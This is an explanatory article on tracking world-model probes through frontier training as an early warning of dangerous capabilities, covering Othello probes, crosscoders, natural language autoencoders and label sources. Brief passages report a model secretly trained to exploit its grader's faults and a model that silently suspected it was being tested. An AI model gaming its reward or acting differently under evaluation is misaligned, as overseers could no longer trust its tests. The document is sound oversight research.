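# Practical obstacles to tracking world-model probes during frontier training runs

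## What a world-model probe measures and what tracking one would involve

A world-model probe is a small classifier that estimates a fact about some domain, such as which piece stands on a square of a game board, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing its input. Researchers have mostly fitted such probes to networks that had finished training. Tracking a probe would mean refitting it repeatedly while a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) is still being trained, and treating a rising score as an early sign of a new capability. A developer who learned of a dangerous ability before it showed in the model's behaviour could test for it, add safeguards or stop the run.

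### Activations, training stages and checkpoints

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It does this through a series of layers, each of which computes one list of numbers per token from the lists of the layer below. These lists are the network's activations. A small network with 8 layers and 512 numbers per list produces 160 lists, or about 82,000 numbers, for a text of 20 tokens. The activations differ from text to text, but the weights, which are the adjustable numbers that determine how each layer computes, change only during training.

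Training changes the weights in many small steps, and a large run passes through several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such run in full, for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Midtraining continued the same task on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve coding, mathematics and general knowledge, and a further stage used long documents. Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on worked examples, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. For the larger model, with 32 billion weights, the stages before post-training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about 9 more days.

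In reinforcement learning, unlike in the earlier stages, the model generates its own training text, and training raises the reward that text earns, for instance for code that passes a test (*Controllable AI*, 2026). The text therefore changes as the model changes, which makes activations harder to compare over time. A monitor cannot skip this stage, since Ettinger and colleagues observed gains at every step of post-training.

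A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Anyone who has one can load it, feed it text and record its activations, as if training had stopped there. *OLMo* (2024) reports the release of more than 500 checkpoints of its model, one for every 1,000 training steps, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports thousands for that model's successor.

### The world and the data

"World model" has several meanings. In reinforcement learning, it usually means a component that predicts the results of actions. Interpretability researchers mean something weaker, which *MetaOthello* (2026) defines as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives this weaker sense a definition that experimenters can test.

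Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is the actual living room. A camera turns the room into data, X, by an observation function α. The network computes activations from the data (a function f₁) and motor commands from the activations (a function f₂). The candidate world model, M, is a simple floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. One can arrive at that plan by looking at the room, through a function φ, or by decoding the network's activations, through a function g. The network contains the world model if the two routes agree, at least to a good approximation:

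g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w), for every state w of the world.

Both g and φ have to come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, such as linear ones. Otherwise, g could be a powerful program that worked out the floor plan by itself, and its success would reveal little about the network.

This definition does not depend on how well a system performs. A program that looks up every tic-tac-toe position in a table predicts the next board perfectly, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't think it is useful to say that the program has a model of the game.

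They also insist on distinguishing the world from data about it, such as a room from a camera image or a chessboard from a list of moves, which the probing literature does not always do. If the data already contain the room's floor plan in a simple form, finding it in the activations shows only that the network preserved it. They therefore call a world model "learned" only when no comparably simple function extracts it from the data. This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding a linear map of the world's cities inside a language model is not by itself evidence that the network computed one.

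Two more of their conditions matter for monitoring. A world model is "emergent" if no simple function recovers it from the network's output either. A representation of sentiment in a network trained to label the sentiment of reviews is not emergent, because the network outputs sentiment directly. (Other writers use "emergent" differently, for abilities that appear suddenly.) A world model is "local" if it holds only for some situations, and the three authors suspect that general-purpose systems have only local world models. If they are right, a developer would need separate probes for separate domains.

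### How a linear probe works

A probe plays the part of g. The fact it estimates is the target variable, and the correct values of that fact are the ground truth. Suppose the target variable is whether a black disc stands on a certain square. Let **a** be the activations at one layer and one token. A linear probe computes

predicted probability = σ(**w** · **a** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

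The product **w** · **a** multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and the sigmoid function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Geometrically, **w** is a direction in the space of activations, and the further **a** lies along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to a black disc.

To train the probe, a researcher runs many inputs through the network and records **a** and the true label y (1 or 0) for each. An optimiser then picks the **w** and b that minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability. This penalty grows steeply as the probe assigns more probability to the wrong answer. The network's own weights stay fixed. For a variable with three values, the probe computes three scores and converts them into three probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds a small layer between the activations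 and the scores, so it can detect patterns that no single direction captures.

The researcher scores the probe on examples it wasn't trained on. The simplest score is accuracy, and another is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Neither score means much without a baseline. If just over half of all squares are empty, a probe that always answers "empty" is right just over half the time. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about its input, which a probe can use.

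A good probe score shows that a variable can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations partway through the computation, run the remaining layers, and check whether the output changes as it should if the variable had a different value. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recount a well-known case in which a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had one neuron that tracked sentiment. Holding that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and holding it at one made the text positive.

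### The Othello experiment

Much of the research on world-model probes descends from a single experiment on the board game Othello, reported in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips every line of opposing discs that it traps between two of the mover's own. A disc placed early can change colour several times without any later move naming its square. The record of moves therefore does not directly give the current colour of each disc, which provides the required distinction between data (the moves) and world (the board).

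The network, Othello-GPT, had 8 layers with 512 numbers per token. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It started from random weights, with no information about the rules or which squares are adjacent, and learned only to predict the next move in a game record. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another trained on most of a collection of about 140,000 human championship games.

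Both versions learned to play legally, and the synthetic one almost never made an illegal move. To check for memorisation, the experimenters chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, which make up a quarter of all possible games. This copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then fitted probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. The ground truth was easy to get, since a short program can replay the moves and output the board. A probe that always answered "empty" would have been wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives each kind of probe's error at its best layer, and the share of positions in which the network's top prediction was an illegal move.

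| Network | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error | Illegal top move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% | 93.29% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% | 5.17% |
| Synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% | 0.01% |

Linear probes did barely better on the trained network than on the untrained one, so the experimenters concluded that the representation was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned that conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showing that linear probes succeed when the labels distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white.

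The intervention test used the nonlinear probes. For each position, the experimenters chose one square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white. They used gradient descent to adjust the activations at the latest move until the probe's output matched the altered board, and repeated this at each layer from the fourth to the last. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Over 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more telling because the network produced suitable moves for boards it cannot have seen in training. This is strong evidence that its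 predictions depend on the board it represents.

### From a finished network to a training run

The table's rows for the untrained and synthetic networks are, in effect, the two ends of a training run. Between them, the nonlinear probe's error fell from about 25% to under 2% and illegal predictions fell from 93% to almost none, but two end points cannot show which fell first. The monitoring proposal depends on that order. It would measure the probes at successive checkpoints, and if the board became readable before the model learned to play legally, the probe would give warning. The lead time is the interval between the warning and the capability.

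Researchers hoped to predict capabilities from a network's internals before there was any worked-out plan for doing so with world-model probes. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) devote a section to predicting capabilities that arise during training or fine-tuning. They expect a better understanding of how mechanisms form to help, but add that researchers would first have to describe how a network's structure changes throughout learning, whereas most work describes a network after training. Elsewhere in the review, they argue for such predictions on policy grounds, since advance notice of a dangerous capability would give companies time to prepare safeguards and governments time to issue guidance. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related suggestion of looking for levels of training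 loss (the model's average prediction error) at which classes of capability tend to appear.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives the most direct account of internal precursors as a possible early-warning signal. A precursor is a change inside a model that comes before the capability does. The clearest example comes from small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. These networks fit their training examples early, fail on new ones for a long time, then improve abruptly. Internal measurements show the general solution growing steadily while the networks still fail on new examples. In language models, attention patterns that follow grammatical structure have appeared before scores on a grammar test rose. These precursors are circuits and attention patterns, so they support the case for world-model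 probes only by analogy. Barez and colleagues also note that nearly all such findings are retrospective, because researchers studied the finished mechanism first and then looked for it in old checkpoints. They outline a loop of monitoring, intervening and re-evaluating during training, and report that no published system runs the full loop at scale.

Developers already track behaviour in this way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes running capability evaluations on several "snapshots" taken during training and considering the trend across them, along with the release candidate's results, when judging a model's risk. Probes would be worth adding to those tests only if their readings changed early enough before the test results to be useful. In a 47-day run, a lead time of 5% of the run is a little over two days.

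### The procedure in six steps

1. Choose the target variables. For skill at attacking computer networks, one candidate might be which machines the attacker controls at each point of an exercise. If the capability turns out not to depend on the chosen variable, the curve can stay flat while the capability arrives.

2. Label them. Each test input needs its ground truth, which in Othello a short program supplies. Most domains of concern have no such program, and errors in the labels distort every score that follows.

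3. Record activations and fit the probes. The team selects layers and tokens, trains a probe on each, and scores it against baselines such as an untrained network. A probe can still score well by picking up surface cues in the text that merely go along with the variable.

4. Repeat over checkpoints. The team either applies an old probe unchanged to each new checkpoint or fits a fresh one every time. Activations can rearrange themselves as training proceeds, so an old probe's score may drop although the network has lost nothing.

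5. Set a warning rule. Before the run starts, the team decides how large a rise, lasting for how many checkpoints, counts as a warning. With a single frontier run and few past cases to calibrate on, it has little basis for estimating how often the rule will miss a capability or raise a false alarm.

6. Act and report. A warning might lead to extra behavioural tests, a change in the training data, a return to an earlier checkpoint or a notice to a regulator. Once training decisions or legal duties depend on the score, the developer has a reason to prefer one reading over another, and training itself may shift the score without changing the capability.

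## Choosing what to probe for before the capability exists

A probe measures only the variable it was trained to predict. The Othello probes classified squares as black, white or empty, and their scores would have been the same whether or not the network also represented which discs had just flipped. A monitoring plan therefore has to specify its variables before the run starts. A developer who keeps every checkpoint can probe them later for a new variable, but by then the model may already have the capability.

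### The Othello labels

When Li, Hopkins and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty, linear probes did poorly and nonlinear ones did well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* uses different labels to probe the same network, the version trained on synthetic games. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, so a black disc that never flips still changes its label at every move. The table compares the probes' accuracy in predicting the state of a square. The baseline in the first row always predicts the most common state of that square at that point in a game.

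| Probe and labels | Earliest layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without a network | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Linear; black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear; black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The gap arises because a linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, and a disc's colour is a product. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"), and let s be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is m × s, which no weighted sum of m and s can equal. A high m means a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's turns, so the two relationships cancel out over a whole game. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so it succeeded even with black/white labels.

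The failed probes' score fits this explanation. A game starts with 4 of the 64 squares filled and each move fills one more, so on average about 47% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 73% of the time, and the linear black-and-white probes did only slightly better, at 75%.

The new directions also passed the intervention test. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added the "mine" direction to the activations at each layer to turn an opponent's disc into the current player's. The network's errors about legal moves on the altered board fell from 2.72 to 0.10 per position, slightly below the 0.12 of the older, more elaborate method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

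A developer tracking linear black-and-white probes through this network's training would have seen the error fall only from 26.7% to 20.4%, and might have concluded that no world model was forming, even though the network was learning an almost perfect one. Poor probe accuracy can mean that the representation is missing, or that the developer chose the wrong variable or the wrong form of the right variable. Running a nonlinear probe alongside the linear one gives some protection, although a more flexible probe may do part of the computation itself.

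Nanda found the new labels by examining single neurons of the finished network. On odd moves, one neuron responded to a white disc on one square together with a black disc on another; on even moves, it responded to the same pair with the colours swapped. During a training run, there is no finished network to examine. In this case, though, careful thought about the task could have led to the same labels. Swapping the colour of every disc and whose turn it is leaves the legal moves unchanged, so a network can predict them without representing absolute colour.

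### Deriving variables from a task

That argument generalises to a method for listing variables to probe for. Researchers first describe the feared capability as a task, precisely enough to say what a good next step would be in a given situation. They then compare pairs of histories. If two histories call for different next steps, a competent agent's internal state must differ between them, and that difference is a candidate variable. Researchers can drop any distinction that never affects the next step, such as absolute colour in Othello.

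A candidate is suitable for probing only if someone can find its correct value, it means the same thing in every test case, and the input does not give it directly. "Empty" in Othello fails the last condition, because a square is empty unless its token has already appeared in the game. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could read this with 98.9% accuracy after the attention step of the first layer. A probe for empty squares would probably score well long before the network could play.

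A developer might want early notice that a model can maintain a large program for weeks without supervision. The model would have to fix faults, keep the automatic tests passing and work with people who change the same code. To do this, it would need to track at least which files have changed, which tests fail and what its colleagues believe. Each of these has an obvious label and a less obvious one that bears more directly on the next step.

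| State | Obvious label | Label tied to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Has anyone edited this file? | Has this file changed since the tests last ran? |
| Tests | Did this test fail in the last run? | Would this test fail now? |
| A colleague's beliefs | What did the colleague last write about this function? | Does the colleague's picture of this function still match the code? |

Edits usually appear in the agent's transcript next to the file's name, so a probe for "edited" could succeed by detecting a name beside an editing command. The more useful cases are changes that the agent has to infer, like the discs flipped by a move in Othello. For example, a merge or a formatting script can change forty files without naming any of them, and the agent has to work out which ones changed. It also matters whether an edit came before or after the last test run, because only a later edit makes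 the results out of date and calls for further action.

Every Othello game has the same 64 squares, so a probe for one square always means the same thing, but "file 17" is a different file in every project. A workable design for files would record the activations wherever a file's name appears and fit one probe to the same yes-or-no question about whichever file is named.

The transcript contains the printed result of the last test run, which the agent can simply copy. After an unchecked edit, the agent has to work out how the parts of the program depend on each other to infer whether a test would now fail. That inference is much closer to the skill the developer is worried about.

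A colleague's beliefs about the program have no counterpart in Othello, where both players see the same board. Two histories might differ only in whether a colleague read the message saying that a function now returns a different kind of value. If the colleague missed it, the agent should explain the change before relying on the colleague's next piece of code. Because people are right about most things, a probe that actually tracks the state of the program will look like a probe of the colleague's beliefs on ordinary examples. The test set therefore needs plenty of cases in which the colleague is wrong.

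Even a good list of this kind covers only the states a model must represent to do the task, and a model might represent all of them and still be unable to write the repair. A rising probe score would then show only that the model had acquired part of what the capability requires.

### Where the derivation breaks

The method assumes that a competent agent must represent the states on the list. Othello-GPT is a partial counterexample. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg recorded the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest layer at which the network's top predictions were all legal moves. If the network always computed its moves from the board, the full board should appear at an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appeared first, and this became more common as the board filled up. Late in a game most empty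 squares are legal moves anyway, so the network may have used a shortcut that didn't need the full board. But when the experimenters altered the represented board in 1,000 endgames, the predictions still followed the altered board, with only 0.11 errors per position. The network therefore appears to have used both the board and the shortcut.

A software agent has many more ways to avoid keeping the list of changed files in its activations. It can run a command that prints the list, or write notes to itself and reread them. An agent that looks up the list at the right moment has little need to represent it the rest of the time, so a developer who probed for it between lookups could see a flat curve while the agent became steadily better at its job.

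The list may also leave out concepts that matter. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found, unexpectedly, that Othello-GPT represented which discs the latest move had flipped. Their probe for this scored 97.1 out of 100 on F1, which suits rare events better than accuracy does. The network also used the information, since removing the "flipped" direction for one disc cut its errors on the correspondingly altered board from 1.69 to 0.49. They found this variable because they thought to test for it, in a game with simple rules. A model that is learning to run a cyberattack or design an experiment may depend on distinctions that people have no words for.

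Even a correct list of what to probe for doesn't show the order in which the items will emerge during training. Researchers know the order for a few simple skills. For example, induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, build on simpler attention components that look back one token. Most capabilities have no established precursor of this kind. Agents might become able to maintain software in the same week that probes first detect them tracking stale test results, or a whole model generation later.

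### Crosscoders

These problems make it attractive to derive the list of what to probe for from the network itself. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary without labels, by being trained to reproduce the activations using as few features as possible. People then guess what each feature means from the texts on which it is strongest.

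A dictionary fitted to one checkpoint does not carry over to the next. Each new autoencoder numbers its features differently, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that matching them is error-prone because dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features. A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting all the checkpoints at once. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to follow features through the training of two open models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B.

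Let a_t(x) be the activations of checkpoint t at token x. The crosscoder computes one shared list of feature strengths f(x) from all the checkpoints together, and then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations separately:

f(x) = S(Σ_t E_t a_t(x) + b)

â_t(x) = D_t f(x) + c_t

The function S leaves most feature strengths at zero. E_t and D_t are the encoding and decoding weights for checkpoint t, and b and c_t are constant shifts. Training minimises

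Σ_t ‖a_t(x) − â_t(x)‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i Ω(f_i(x) · ‖D_t,i‖),

where D_t,i is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t and Ω is a function that charges for every feature in use. The number λ sets how heavily that charge counts against accurate reconstruction.

The second term makes the method useful for tracking. If a feature does not yet exist at checkpoint t, a long D_t,i only worsens the reconstruction and adds to the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. Plotting the length of D_t,i against t therefore gives a growth curve for feature i without anyone having to specify the feature in advance.

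Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 public checkpoints, 20 of them from the first 10,000 of 143,000 training steps. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 features. Some features were present in the random starting weights and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, and once formed they usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. More complex features tended to peak later, though the evidence for this is modest. A language model graded 100 features for complexity, and the grades correlated with peak time at 0.31.

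They also connected features to behaviour. One task was to choose the right verb form in phrases such as "The teachers near the desk are". Removing a few tens of features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few tens recovered it. Features for plural nouns formed first, and features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" came later. Several features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. This matters for anyone who tracks a single variable, since a skill can persist while the features behind it change.

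So a crosscoder finds variables that nobody listed, but researchers still have to interpret them. Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out kinds of feature that earlier research had already described, and labelled the rest by summarising the texts that activated them most. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints. Its features include detectors for word fragments such as "-ans" and "-ists", and some of those with the largest or smallest effects on the task have no label because the researchers could not interpret them. Interpretation would be harder for a developer in the middle of a run, who would have to decide which of thousands of growing features belongs to a capability that has not appeared yet.

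Crosscoders are also hard to use while a run is in progress. Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to checkpoints from the entire run and scaled each growth curve so that its highest point was 1, but partway through a run nobody knows where the highest point will be. The absolute height can't be used instead, at least in the related method of *Learning to Read Out*, where multiplying a feature's whole curve by a constant doesn't change the fit and only the curve's shape is meaningful. A live monitor would have to refit the crosscoder as checkpoints arrived, and the memory and computation needed grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. The behavioural tests so far concern grammar and repeated text, so they don't show whether a crosscoder would isolate something like a board position or the state of a test suite.

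### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two altered copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single list of activations in place of a word and describes it in fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to reproduce the original activations.

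Without preparation the verbaliser writes nonsense, so both copies first practise on summaries of ordinary text that another model has written. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser whenever the reconstructor gets close to the original activations h with its attempt ĥ, and the reconstructor learns from the same errors. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

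where E means the average over many examples and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The practice stage reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training 0.6 to 0.8, on three of Anthropic's Claude models. Nothing in the reward requires the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They nevertheless became more informative as training went on, according to tests in which the experimenters knew what the activations should contain.

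The best argument for the method comes from a fault in early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the language of the reply well before the reply began. In one case they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples. A monitoring plan written in advance would be unlikely to list "the user's supposed native language" among its variables. However, the researchers went looking for a cause only after they had seen the strange replies.

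In another test, an AI agent had to find out why a Claude model behaved oddly. Researchers had secretly trained the model to exploit known faults in the system that graded its answers. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find this cause without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The choice of layer still mattered, as an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint detected the concept of faults in the grader, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

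Plotting a curve from the descriptions still requires someone to name the idea being measured. To measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was undergoing a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and had a second model judge whether any of the descriptions mentioned a test. Someone had to choose that idea and write instructions for recognising it. The judge flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never voiced any suspicion. On one evaluation, however, this method found fewer cases than reading the model's own written reasoning did. Because the idea is named after the descriptions exist, researchers can search old descriptions for a new idea without training another probe.

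The descriptions also contain false claims about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check these claims and found false ones at "a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat throughout training even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean history, the description cited a royal chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more often true. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

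This pattern of errors is awkward for tracking world models because the verbaliser is wrong most often about specific details, which are what a world-model probe is meant to read. "The login test fails and the payment test passes" is a detail of this kind, while "the text concerns a failing test suite" is only a theme. Checks against the input text also cannot show how often the verbaliser is wrong about something the model has inferred for itself.

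A deeper objection is that the verbaliser is an entire language model, not the simple decoding function that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require. If its output is that a test would now fail, it may have inferred this itself from partial information in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the risk and note that linear probes have less capacity to produce invented content.

The compute required also limits the method. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, the method's reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and the team considers it infeasible to describe every token of a large reinforcement learning run. One autoencoder does seem to work on related versions of the same model, which would avoid retraining at each checkpoint, but the team did not study this carefully.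 The earliest pretraining checkpoints are a separate problem, because a copy of a model that cannot yet write sentences cannot produce descriptions.

Tools that need fewer resources offer less of this freedom. A "lens" uses one linear map per layer to translate activations into words from the model's vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in informal notes in *Circuits Updates* that a new version, the J++ lens, brings out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. It needs no list of target variables, but it may miss concepts that don't correspond to any token.

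### What the laboratories expect from these tools

Ideally, a developer would have a complete account of how a model works and could read off the variables that matter. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued such an account for years, but it has proved difficult to obtain. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team has now turned to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic now uses tools of this type in its production monitors, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable progress.

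For now, a developer has to list the variables by hand, and the discovery tools are most useful for suggesting entries. The natural place to use them is the previous generation of models. If last year's model can maintain a small program for a day, researchers can compare its successful and failed attempts, look for states that it represents only when it succeeds, and turn those into labelled probes before the next run begins. This list will suit a new model that solves the task the same way, but it will miss a capability that depends on something the old model never represented.

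## Finding correct labels outside games

A short program can label the positions in an Othello game by replaying it. Outside games, a developer has to choose among less convenient sources of labels: simulators, published reference data, scenes written from known facts, records of an agent's environment, and the judgement of people or other models. This choice involves a tradeoff between exactness and coverage, because the most exact sources cover only a small part of what a frontier model reads.

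### Programs that compute the state

In checkers, as in Othello, a program can supply the correct labels. *CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) trained small networks to predict the next character in records of checkers games. Linear probes read the state of each of the 32 playable squares better from trained networks than from networks with random weights. One network, trained on randomly generated games, rarely wrote a fully legal game, yet its probes were about as accurate as those on a network trained on human games. This may be partly because a single wrong character made a whole game count as illegal. Still, a probe can give early warning only if it works on a network whose output is still poor, as it did here.

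Video games offer equally exact labels, because an emulator stores quantities such as the ball's position in its simulated memory. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate a game by predicting what comes next. It used 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong. The score was R², the fraction of variance explained, which falls below 0 when a probe does worse than guessing the average. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, linear probes reached 0.85 on IRIS and 0.81 on DIAMOND, compared with −1.31 for a probe on the raw pixels. For the paddle's position, a probe on the raw pixels reached 0.999. The paddle labels were as correct as the ball labels, but they describe something that the input gives directly, as "empty" does in Othello.

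Developers with exact labels must also choose which situations to test. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses probes to read the state of a hidden automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states, from agents trained by reinforcement learning. An agent that keeps the machine in a few familiar states makes the probe's task easier without representing the state any better. The paper therefore also uses probes on data from random play. If a developer collected test cases from the agent's own behaviour during a training run, the score would change whenever that behaviour changed.

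*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) argues that a probe can support strong conclusions when there is an exact model of the process behind the data, and demonstrates this in a synthetic grid world. Nobody has such a model for ordinary text. The checkers records use 17 different characters, but frontier models are trained on contracts, source code and conversations, and no program can compute the situations these describe.

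### Reference data

Encyclopaedias and public registers cover more of the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) collected six sets of names with known coordinates or dates. They ran each name through a language model and fitted linear probes to predict the place or time from the activations at the name's last token. The results below are for Llama-2-70B, the largest model they tested.

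| Names | Label | Entries | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Coordinates | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | Coordinates | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | Coordinates | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 28,389 | 0.746 |

To reduce noise in the worldwide set, Gurnee and Tegmark dropped places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. The New York set comes from a city register and contains many obscure places, so they expected it to score worst. Filtering by fame gives cleaner labels, but it also selects the facts that appear most often in a model's training data. The choice of filter can change a dataset considerably. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses the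 American places and keeps only 17,381 of them.

A probe can also learn information from its labels that the network doesn't represent. Suppose a network represents only which country a place is in. A probe trained on coordinates could still produce a respectable world map by learning the average latitude and longitude of each country. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location, with 0.5 as chance. For Llama-2-70B, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. The probes tended to put the omitted countries in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the network does represent space, while the probe memorises the conversion to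 human coordinates.

Reference data cover only recorded facts that rarely change, so they don't include, for example, which server an agent has just restarted. A probe's score on such data may also rise during training only because the model has memorised more facts.

### Scenes written from known facts

For changing or invented situations, researchers can choose the facts first and write the text afterwards. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) combines 61 objects and 6 spatial relations into sentences such as "The cup is above the table", each labelled with coordinates. Linear probes on a small Llama model recovered the relations almost perfectly. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed the model's answer as intended in 74.3% of 600 trials, though the rate varied from 100% for "above" to 5% for "behind".

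A probe can do well on such sentences by learning the template. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tested probes on less predictable wording. They randomly chose where each of two people lives, what each does for a living and what each likes to eat, then put these six facts into template sentences. Another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rewrote each text as a short story and translated the story into Spanish. The same labels applied to all three versions.

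The method uses linear probes to find the names, countries, jobs and foods in the text, and matches each attribute to a person using a measure of similarity between activations. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on templates only. The method recovered exactly the right set of facts for 97% of template texts, 55% of stories and 26% of Spanish stories, with one wrong fact in six counting as failure. The average overlap between the recovered and correct sets was 0.90 for the stories and 0.78 for the Spanish ones.

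Some of that decline may come from the labels. If the rewriting model drops a fact or makes it unclear, the old label no longer fits the new text. When questioned directly, the probed model recovered the exact set for 93% of the stories but only 40% of the Spanish ones. Either the model reads Spanish less well or some of the Spanish texts no longer match their labels, and a developer would have to check a sample by hand to find out.

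A researcher can also attach a correct label to the wrong point in a text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used texts that describe putting objects in seven boxes and moving some of the objects, then end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At the last word, probes on CodeLlama-13B for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30% accuracy (chance was about 12%). Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the queried box came close to 90% (chance was 50%). The researchers knew the correct contents of all seven boxes in every case, but the model apparently gathered the relevant facts only once the question was clear. A developer who probed for the full state would conclude that the model could not track the boxes.

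*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) probed for a beaker's final contents in the activations at the words that first described that beaker. Anyone labelling a scene must therefore decide where in the text the model should represent each fact, and the facts alone don't settle this. Such scenes also contain only what their writers thought to include, so they are a poor source of the unexpected side effects that an agent meets in a real project.

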